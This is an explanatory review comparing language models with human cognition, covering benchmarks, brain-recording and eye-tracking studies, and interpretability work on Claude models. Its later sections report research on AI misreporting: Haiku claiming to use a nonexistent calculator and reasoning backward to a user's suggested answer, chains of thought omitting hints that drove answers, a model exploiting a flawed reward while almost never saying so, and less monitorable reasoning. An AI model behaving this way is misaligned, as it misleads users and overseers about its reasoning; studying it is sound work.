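Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with people on NeuroCognition, a benchmark made up of three tests that psychologists use to study thinking and memory. In Raven's matrices, participants work out which item completes a pattern. In the spatial memory test, they open boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. In the Wisconsin card test, they sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour, that changes without warning.

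The memory and card tests came in several versions, with text or pictures and at two levels of difficulty. The researchers ranked these versions by score for each model and for 11 young adults, then computed rank correlations. GPT-5's ranking correlated with people's at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, compared with a median of 0.787 between two people. For the other eight models, the correlation was around zero or negative. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have a human-like sensitivity to what makes these tasks hard.

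But this correlation compares whole versions of the tests, not individual puzzles. There were six versions of the memory test and four of the card test, and the reported p-values are consistent with a correlation across all ten. People scored higher on every version of the memory test than on any version of the card test. This is partly because players lose marks for wrong guesses, which they usually have to make to discover a new card rule. A model that also did better on all the memory versions, but ranked the versions within each test at random, would have an average correlation of 0.73 with people. GPT-5's 0.72 could therefore come entirely from the difference between the two tests.

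The other models' low correlations may be largely due to trouble with pictures. Several scored near zero on the harder memory test that used only pictures, though people found it fairly easy. If a model can't reliably tell which box is which, its ranking will differ from people's, whatever its memory is like.

Comparing scores with and without help is more informative. People averaged 0.90 on the memory test when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a list of them, and they blamed their mistakes mainly on forgetting. The models always had the full list in their context. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 when the researchers added text, although the text contained no new information. Haznitrama and colleagues infer that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have.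 The claim about people is well supported, but the claim about models is less certain because GPT-5 may have misread the pictures, and the best models matched or exceeded people on text alone.

### Mistakes that models and people share

In the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning applied to dogs would conclude that dogs are flowers. People accept such arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models (*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2024).

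Models and people may still make this mistake for different reasons. A model could accept the argument because "Roses are flowers" is a likely sentence, just as GPT-4 decoded messages better when they were likely. A person may accept it because they check the conclusion against what they know and don't look closely at the logic. The reasons may also be more alike than this, since much of what people believe is also what they often hear. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing conclusions that are true but rarely written down.

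To follow the grammar of "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to connect "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lappin describes how people, like older neural networks, make more mistakes as more nouns come between a subject and its verb. Versions of GPT-2 were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" but did worse than guessing with them. People usually cope better with the longer sentences.

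Lampinen pointed out that this difference might come from how the test was run, because the researchers had given people instructions but not the models. When he put two example sentences in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better on almost all the sentences. One explanation that Lappin cites is that models have perfect access to the earlier words, while people's memory is limited. As models improve, they may therefore stop making some of the mistakes they once shared with people.

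Lappin also reviews cases where a model succeeded when it should have failed. Researchers turned sentences into nonsense and used them to train BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT still scored far too well on meaningful sentences, so it was probably relying on superficial cues. In a study of neurology quizzes, Claude 3.5 got 76.8 per cent right both with and without the brain scans, and beat two of three human experts. It evidently made most of its diagnoses from the written description of the symptoms.

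Models' stories are also more predictable than people's. When people and five models wrote stories about the same film images, predicting the next token in the people's stories was, on average, about as hard for Qwen3-VL as choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. For the other models' stories, it was like choosing among three or four. This fits the preference for likely text, but models trained on similar data may also be better at predicting one another's writing.

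Lappin concludes that models rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition rather than deep, general reasoning. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence about language. Much of it comes from BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. The planning study he cites found that models' accuracy fell quickly as problems got larger, but it didn't test people, whose accuracy might also fall quickly.

### A different process is not a limit on ability

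Researchers have sometimes concluded that models lack an ability because they fail where people succeed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this conclusion follows only if abilities are all-or-nothing. By that standard, belief bias would show that people can't reason. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, and they expected better prompts to raise the scores.

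The gap between models and people on a test can narrow within months, so a low score doesn't show the limit of what models could ever do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that resemble simple video games, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, reported in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that the best model scored 0.50 per cent at the launch in March 2026. In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that it uses to compare models. That score doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra solves the puzzles as people do. To find out, researchers would need to compare which puzzles it still fails, and how, with the mistakes people make on the way to a solution.

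## Brain recordings and eye movements during reading

Researchers can also compare language models with people who are still reading or listening, before they give any answer. Scanners and electrodes record brain activity, and cameras record where readers' eyes stop and when they jump back. The numbers inside a model predict some of the brain activity, particularly when people listen to an ordinary story. They match it much less well for sentences that differ mainly in who does what to whom. Part of a model can also match brain activity without contributing much to the model's answers.

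### Predicting brain activity from embeddings

Suppose a person and a model receive the same story. For every word, the researchers take the contextual embedding from one of the model's layers and the activity at one place in the person's brain around the time of the word. They then look for weights that turn one into the other:

predicted activity = w₀ + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The e's are the numbers in the word's embedding, and the weights w are the same for every word. A program chooses the weights that best predict the recordings for, say, nine-tenths of the words in the story. The researchers then apply those weights to the remaining tenth and correlate the predictions with the recordings. They test on unseen words because a formula with dozens of weights will always fit some of the random noise in a recording, and that noise won't recur in the rest of the story.

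Neuroscientists call this an encoding model. The formula only multiplies and adds, so any information it uses must already be in the embedding in a fairly simple form. But it can use any part of the embedding and ignore the rest. If a brain area responds more strongly to rare words, and the embedding reflects how rare a word is, the formula will predict that area's activity even if the model and the brain have nothing else in common.

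*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) cites studies in which untrained networks predicted brain activity well. In others, shuffling the words in the sentences lowered the prediction scores only modestly. One analysis found that static embeddings and the rate at which words arrived accounted for most of the variation in brain activity that language models could explain. A good score therefore means that the embeddings and the brain activity vary together from word to word, which can happen without a shared mechanism.

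Researchers also disagree about what explains the match. *Beyond next-word prediction* describes two views. One is that people and models are sensitive to the same statistical patterns in language. The other is that models have also learned to represent some linguistic structure the way people do.

### Deeper layers and later brain activity

Some of the best evidence for similarity between language models and people comes from electrodes inside the skull, which record the timing of brain activity far more precisely than a scanner can. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) studied nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Doctors had placed the electrodes according to the patients' medical needs, and seven patients had electrodes in the language areas being studied. Most of the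 analysis concerns 46 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region that includes Broca's area.

The researchers gave the same story to GPT-2 XL, the largest, 48-layer version of GPT-2. For each layer, they fitted a separate encoding model at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, and noted which moment gave the best predictions. The main results cover the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL had ranked as most likely to come next.

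In the inferior frontal gyrus, early layers predicted brain activity best around the start of a word, and deeper layers did so somewhat later. The correlation between a layer's number and the timing of its best predictions was 0.85. This correlation measures how regular the order was, not how accurately the model predicted brain activity. Layer 22, near the middle, had the best predictions overall.

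The order was even more regular in two other language areas, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. In one of them, the temporal pole, the first layer's predictions were best about 100 milliseconds before a word began, and the last layer's were best about 400 milliseconds after it began. There was no clear order in an area close to the part of the brain that first processes sound. The researchers found similar results with Llama 2 and with words that GPT-2 XL had failed to predict.

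Goldstein and colleagues also tested the simpler explanation that early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current one, and the layers between them a mixture of the two. They made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first layer with the last, and found that the real layers followed the brain's timing more closely. They then tried descriptions of each word from traditional linguistics, covering its sounds, parts, grammar and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well and in no clear order, though they acknowledge that other versions of these descriptions might do better.

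The order is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 48 layers starts from the output of the one before, so they are not independent observations, but the pattern also held up in an analysis that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients. The meaning of the order is less clear, because any system that starts with the word itself and gradually brings in the context might match the brain's timing, whatever steps it uses. The peaks before a word begins could come from listeners predicting the word or from activity left over from earlier words, and the embeddings contain information about both.

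Goldstein and colleagues see the match as evidence that models and brains share computational principles. But they also point out that a model passes each word through a stack of separate layers, while the brain seems to go through similar stages over time within a single area. They suggest that a recurrent network, which applies the same circuit repeatedly, might resemble the brain more.

### Sentences with the roles swapped

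In a podcast, sentences about different things mostly use different words, so a model can tell them apart without representing who did what to whom. To remove this shortcut, Fodor and his co-authors wrote 108 sentences in six sets, each made up of variations on one sentence. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Some variants add or replace words. Others swap the roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which has the same words but a very different meaning.

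Thirty people read the sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers used representational similarity analysis rather than an encoding model. For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar the model's embeddings were, then computed the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities, controlling for sentence length. A positive correlation means that sentences with similar embeddings also tend to produce similar brain activity.

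The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs. Across all of them, embeddings from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, correlated positively with brain activity. But a simple average of static word embeddings, which ignores word order, did equally well. The result was different for the 918 pairs in which both sentences came from the same set. The table shows the correlations for these pairs with brain activity in the language areas and with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

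| Source of the similarities | Brain activity | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer embeddings (mean of five models) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate embeddings for each role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, when asked to rate the pairs | – | 0.838 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | – |

The correlation for transformers is negative because their embeddings of swapped sentences were very similar, while people's brain activity for those sentences differed. Seven of the eight transformers had negative correlations, and the eighth, DefSent, did too once the researchers accounted for how similar the sentences looked.

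Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers don't combine words and structure into a sentence representation as the brain does, but their results make the brain data hard to interpret. People's similarity ratings of the same sentence pairs had almost no correlation with brain activity, so a model that judged similarity exactly as people do would have scored about zero, only slightly above the transformers. The ratings came from different people doing a different task from those in the scanner, which may explain part of this. The graph model also matched the visual areas best, which is odd for a model of meaning and suggests that the look of the sentences influenced the measurements. However, the pattern across the four types of model stayed the same when the researchers allowed for activity in the visual areas.

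The ratings alone support a narrower conclusion, that information about who brought whom to whom has too little influence on the embedding of the whole sentence. Fodor and colleagues claim only this. People agreed closely with one another about these pairs, and OpenAI's embeddings gave the swapped sentences higher similarity than people did. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 directly, its ratings matched people's better than any other method's did. GPT-4 also labelled the roles for the most successful model in the brain comparison. Language models can evidently work out these roles, as Fodor and colleagues also say.

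### How long people look at a word

A more direct test of prediction uses reading times, because people tend to look longer at unexpected words. Surprisal theory holds that the difficulty of a word depends on its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected it is in context. In stories and news articles, surprisal values from language models predict how long people spend on each word. The theory also applies to garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people at first take the dog to be what the hiker found, and have to revise this at "was". Adding "that" after "found" prevents this misreading.

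Earlier studies found that models predict some slowdown at words that show readers they have misread a sentence, but far too little. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites an estimate that the predicted slowdown is a tenth to a thirtieth of the real one. That estimate comes from self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word, so it can't separate the time spent recognising a word from the time spent recovering from a misreading.

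Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, separated the two by tracking the eyes of 368 people as they read whole sentences. They first used ordinary sentences from news and novels to fit a formula of this kind:

reading time = a + b × surprisal + terms for the word's length, frequency and position

If b were 12 milliseconds per bit, a word with five more bits of surprisal would take 60 milliseconds longer to read. The researchers then applied the formula to the misleading sentences. If surprisal is all that matters, the value of b from ordinary sentences should predict their reading times too.

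The next table shows how much the ambiguity affected readers at the word that resolves it, such as "was", and at the following word. The figures are averages over three types of garden-path sentence.

| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers, at the word | Closest model | Readers, at the next word | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading time, when readers then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
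| How much more often readers went back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until readers moved on, when they went back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal came close to predicting the extra reading time when readers carried on to the next word. Sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell" were one exception, with a slowdown at the following word three times as large as GPT-2's surprisal predicted. When readers went back to earlier words, surprisal explained very little of the extra time.

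Higher surprisal in the right place would hardly solve this. Even at a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the lower bound of the effect at the following word, 419 milliseconds, would require a surprisal difference of about 34 bits, making the word about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the clear one. According to the model behind that estimate, the highest surprisal of any word in the test sentences was 25 bits.

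The relationship between surprisal and reading time might not be a straight line, so Timkey and colleagues also compared words with the same surprisal. After words with a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who looked back at earlier text took an average of 802 milliseconds to move on in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden-path sentences. A formula that uses surprisal alone can't account for this difference, because it predicts the same time for words with the same surprisal.

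None of the study's 409 sets of surprisal values predicted the rereading. Many of the sets share a design. For example, 152 come from Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The researchers tested each of its eight sizes at 19 points during training. The other models include GPT-2, older types of network, networks with explicit grammar and networks with an artificially poor memory.

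Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, and so matched people less well. Earlier research on natural reading had found the same tendency. Larger models predict text better, but people form their expectations from far less text. A rare name or an unusual construction may therefore be much less predictable to a person than to a large model. If this is the explanation, surprisal becomes less humanlike as models get better at predicting text, and researchers who want to predict reading times may do better with a small, old model.

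According to its title, *An Existence Proof* presents a neural language model whose surprisal can explain garden-path effects. One such model is enough to refute the claim that no language model could do this. It doesn't change the results for the models that Timkey and colleagues tested. A model that explains how much people slow down would also still need to predict when they go back to earlier words and how long they spend rereading them.

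### What readers do when they go back

Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026), in *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis*, used sentences that seem fine until a late word that makes sense only if an earlier word was a mistake. Readers tended to look back at the places where an error was likely, which suggests that they were checking a particular explanation for the problem. A measure of how unexpected the late word was can't capture this.

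A decoder can't revise its internal states for "the dog" once "was" has appeared, but it could do something like reanalysis at later positions. Surprisal is a single number per word and wouldn't necessarily reflect this reanalysis. The eye-movement results therefore show that next-word probabilities are a poor model of rereading, but leave open whether the model's internal states represent the corrected reading of the sentence.

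People may also predict differently from models before they run into any difficulty. Zou, Ding, Poeppel and colleagues studied this in a 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, starting from the premise that working memory is too small for unlimited prediction. According to ESI (2026), a Frankfurt neuroscience institute whose researchers took part, the syntax of what people hear limits when the brain predicts upcoming words and how far ahead it predicts. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, a preprint on the same question, proposes that grouping speech into phrases affects how the brain predicts morphemes, the smallest units of meaning.

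In "the old sailor opened the door", for instance, a listener might predict strongly within "the old sailor" and less at the end of that phrase. A decoder predicts at every position, but it too may be less certain at the boundary, where the next word is usually harder to guess. So the finding shows a difference between people and models only if people predict less at a boundary than the context would allow. That would fit the now-or-never bottleneck, the theory that listeners must group words quickly or lose them.

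### Removing the parts that resemble the brain

Researchers can switch off a part of a model that resembles the brain and see whether the model still works. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) did this with attention heads, the parallel attention operations in each layer. They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly versions of Llama and Qwen.

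The task was to complete a pattern such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People saw icons, and the models received words or symbols, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 adults and recorded their eye movements and EEG (electrical activity measured at the scalp). The group's earlier paper, *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), reported a faint match between EEG from the front of the head and the model layers that best represented the patterns. The group took this as a hint that people and models encode abstract patterns in a similar way.

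In the new study, the researchers ranked every attention head by three scores. The brain score measures how closely the differences in a head's output across the eight pattern types match the differences in people's EEG. The concept score is high if a head's output depends on the pattern but stays much the same when German words or symbols replace the English words. For the third score, the researchers copied a head's output from an intact puzzle into a scrambled one and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

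They then set the outputs of heads to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of heads at random. These are the largest differences, averaged over the 17 models.

| Heads removed first | Accuracy lost beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
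| Best at representing the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The result in the first row was expected, because the researchers had chosen those heads for their effect on the answer. Removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so brain-like heads did contribute something. But they mattered less than the heads that represented the pattern, and a head's brain score was almost unrelated to its measured effect on the answer, with an average correlation of 0.017.

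Some of the brain-like heads gave most weight to a symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People's eyes also tended to rest on that symbol, and the weights of such heads correlated with human gaze in all 17 models, at 0.37 on average. People may look at the symbol because it is also the answer in five of the eight patterns. These heads, however, contributed little to the model's answers. When Pinier and colleagues removed 800 of them from Llama 3.1 70B, its accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, whereas removing 800 random heads brought it below 50.

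This is strong evidence against assuming that any part of a model that resembles the brain must matter to its performance. It is weaker evidence about brain-like parts in general. The brain score depends on one EEG signal and eight patterns, which give only 28 pairs to compare. The signal may also reflect how people inspected the icons as much as how they reasoned. Removing a head may do little damage because other heads do the same job.

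Pinier and colleagues also cite two studies with more favourable results. In one, a model trained to predict brain activity poorly became worse at other tasks. In the other, the units that responded most to language mattered to the model's performance and resembled the brain more than random units did. Pinier and colleagues argue that these results are compatible with their own because those researchers used different methods to select and change parts of their models.

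### Ordinary stories and unusual sentences

Goldstein's group concludes that models and brains process language in surprisingly similar ways, but Fodor's group doubts it. The choice of sentences probably explains much of the disagreement. In Fodor's study, the same embeddings and the same 30 brains gave a positive correlation across all pairs of sentences and a negative one within the sets. A podcast is more like the full collection, because its sentences differ in vocabulary, and a model can predict a lot of brain activity from vocabulary alone.

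Differences in method may explain some of the rest. An encoding model can give a large weight to a few numbers in an embedding, so it could pick up information about roles even if that information hardly changes the embedding as a whole. Fodor's similarity scores use all the numbers, which lets shared words dominate. The same language model could therefore do well by Goldstein's method and badly by Fodor's. fMRI is also too slow to detect stages a few hundred milliseconds apart, so Fodor's results don't contradict the order Goldstein found. Researchers could play sentences with swapped roles to patients with electrodes and check whether deeper layers still match later activity.

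The difference between natural and purpose-built sentences is less clear in the reading results. In Timkey's purpose-built garden-path sentences, surprisal predicted how long people looked at a word before moving on, but it failed when they went back to earlier words. Sentences that force people to revise what they have understood are rare in stories and news, so surprisal can predict ordinary reading fairly well without capturing how people recover from a wrong interpretation.

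Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, Llama 2, Pythia and GPT-4 from 2023, and even the newest models in the pattern study are well over a year old. Most of this work requires a model's internal numbers, which rules out the leading commercial models. Since larger models predicted smaller garden-path effects, surprisal from newer ones seems unlikely to explain rereading better. Reasoning models sometimes return to an earlier step in their chain of thought and correct it, which looks more like what readers do, but none of these studies compared the two.

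## Tracing a model's steps and comparing them with its own account

Removing part of a model, as Pinier and colleagues did with brain-like attention heads, shows how much the part matters but not what it does. Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to trace some of the steps between a prompt and a model's answer. They can also ask the model how it reached the answer and compare its account with the steps they found. In their best-known example, Claude said it had added two numbers using the method children learn at school, but the researchers found that it had used a different one.

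### Features and circuits

A network's layers contain artificial neurons, units that each produce one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. They probably respond this way because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

To get round the problem, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with units called features. In simplified form, the training minimises

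imitation error + λ × total activity of the features

where λ sets how heavily activity counts. The second term keeps most features switched off, so only about a hundred are active at any token. The researchers look at the passages in which a feature is active and the tokens it makes more probable, then give it a label such as "Texas" or "number ending in 6".

To link features into a circuit, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one on a particular prompt:

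contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the link

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2, and its link to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 3. "Dallas" then adds 2 × 3 = 6 to "Texas", and if another feature subtracts 1, "Texas" receives 5 in total. Tracing these contributions back from the answer can produce a graph with millions of links. A program removes the links that matter least, and the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

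The graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the model. For a small test model, the best imitation chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The researchers therefore add correction terms for each prompt that make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these terms. They treat the resulting circuit as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

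### Combining two facts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore seems to have used a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time, rather than only recalling an answer memorized from a similar sentence.

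When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, its output changed to "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised Austin as the answer for Dallas, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

Some of these steps don't depend on the language of the prompt. Haiku used many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt, Haiku produced a suitable synonym in all three languages.

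### Planning a rhyme

Haiku also completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. A model that produces one token at a time could instead have written most of the line before selecting a rhyme.

These features also influenced the words before the rhyme. The "rabbit" features made "like" more probable, because it can begin a comparison that ends in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

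Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. Still, the result shows that a system trained to predict the next token can prepare for later ones. Pretraining scores predictions at every position, so an early internal state that helps predict a later word lowers the total error.

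### Adding 36 and 59

Adults who add 36 and 59 on paper usually start with the ones. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku gave the same answer, 95, but the graph showed two main paths running in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

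The paths then combined. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this answer, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 you would expect by the same reasoning. The answer 98 also doesn't rule out the school method, since 39 + 59 is 98. The path for the size of the sum is better evidence against the school method, because it stayed mostly intact when they suppressed the last digit, whereas in the school method you can't finish the tens until you know whether to carry.

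The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to calculate and to explain calculations in separate ways. Training adjusted its internal numbers until its sums came out right, and it learned to explain them from people's written explanations.

Parts of Haiku's method resemble how many people add, since it has memorised the sums of single digits and also estimates totals. The features it uses for addition were also active in texts that don't mention addition. In a list of references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, apparently to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995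 to 1998.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even their graphs show only a small part of what the model did. The examples are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme or combine two facts, but they don't show how often it does so.

The graphs also treat attention as fixed. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" back only to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found features that mark the correct option only through a separate investigation, and they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

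Another method might give a different account of the addition. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations point out in a joint review that the imitation network can break up geometric patterns in the original model. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas the graphs show something more like a table of memorised sums. But neither account involves carrying a 1, so Haiku's explanation doesn't match either of them.

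A more recent paper, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), used an artificial model with known workings to test the kind of imitation network that Anthropic used. The imitation could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single-step ones, and the penalty on activity encouraged this. Preliminary evidence suggests the same problem occurs in real language models. This error would hide steps rather than invent them, so it casts little doubt on the "Texas" step, but the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" could partly be an artefact. The joint review also reports that a different research group's software found both routes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

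### Does the written reasoning name what drove the answer?

Haiku explained its addition only after answering. A chain of thought comes before the final answer and can influence it, so it might be more accurate than an explanation given afterward. Lindsey and colleagues traced three cases. In one, Haiku wrote out steps for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, and the graph confirmed that it had used the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

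In the third case, the prompt asked for five times this cosine and included the user's own answer, 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5, so that the next line of its working would reach the user's answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the working led to those instead. In the square root problem, Haiku gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

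In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, estimated how common the problem is, which these cases don't show. They gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or an answer hidden in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

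Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of these tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

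The test is narrow. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still contain reasoning that contributed to the answer, and multiple-choice questions often don't require written reasoning. The study also can't distinguish a model that has no access to what influenced it from one that has learned not to mention it. The rates apply to two models from early 2025 and may differ for later ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, which makes the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

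### Asking a model about a planted concept

To test whether a model can report on its own internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) therefore changed a model's states in a known way. He recorded the model's internal numbers as it processed a word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's states in an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one.

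Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and only when Lindsey added it at the most effective layer and strength. It almost never reported a concept when he hadn't added one. Lindsey counted an answer as correct only if the model reported detecting something before it wrote the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own text.

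In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal states, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason. Its answers therefore depended on those states as well as the text. But the invented reasons show that a model can have some access to its internal states and still give a false account of them.

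These results fit with a circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku for distinguishing known from unknown names. Both suggest that models have some usable information about themselves. A 20 per cent success rate under the best conditions is far too low to rely on, but with so few false alarms, guessing can't explain it.

### Concepts that a model can put into words

People cannot describe most of their brain's processing, such as how it controls posture. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a few items at a time enter a shared workspace where other processes can use them. People can report these items and reason with them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

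They measured how a small change in a layer's internal state affects the model's final state, at the same token or a later one, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. Leaving out a rescaling step, they then scored every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × J × h

Here h is the internal state at one position, J is the average effect, and W is the table of numbers the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The highest-scoring words are those the state would make the model more likely to produce at some point, on average across contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J.

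Because the lens is based on effects on output, it is bound to be connected to what a model can say. It is more informative that the same internal patterns also take part in reasoning that never appears in the text. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5. The lens also revealed planned rhymes, which supports the earlier finding with a different method and a newer model.

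Other tasks used the same information without going through these patterns. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
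| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The model must represent Spanish in at least two ways, one for talking about the language and another for writing it. This resembles the difference between being able to name a grammatical rule and being able to speak correctly. Suppressing the ten most active of these patterns at each token also impaired some abilities more than others. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the strongest setting its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero.

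Suppressing these patterns harmed the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly replaced the suppressed patterns. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the calculation and still leave out a hint that determined the answer.

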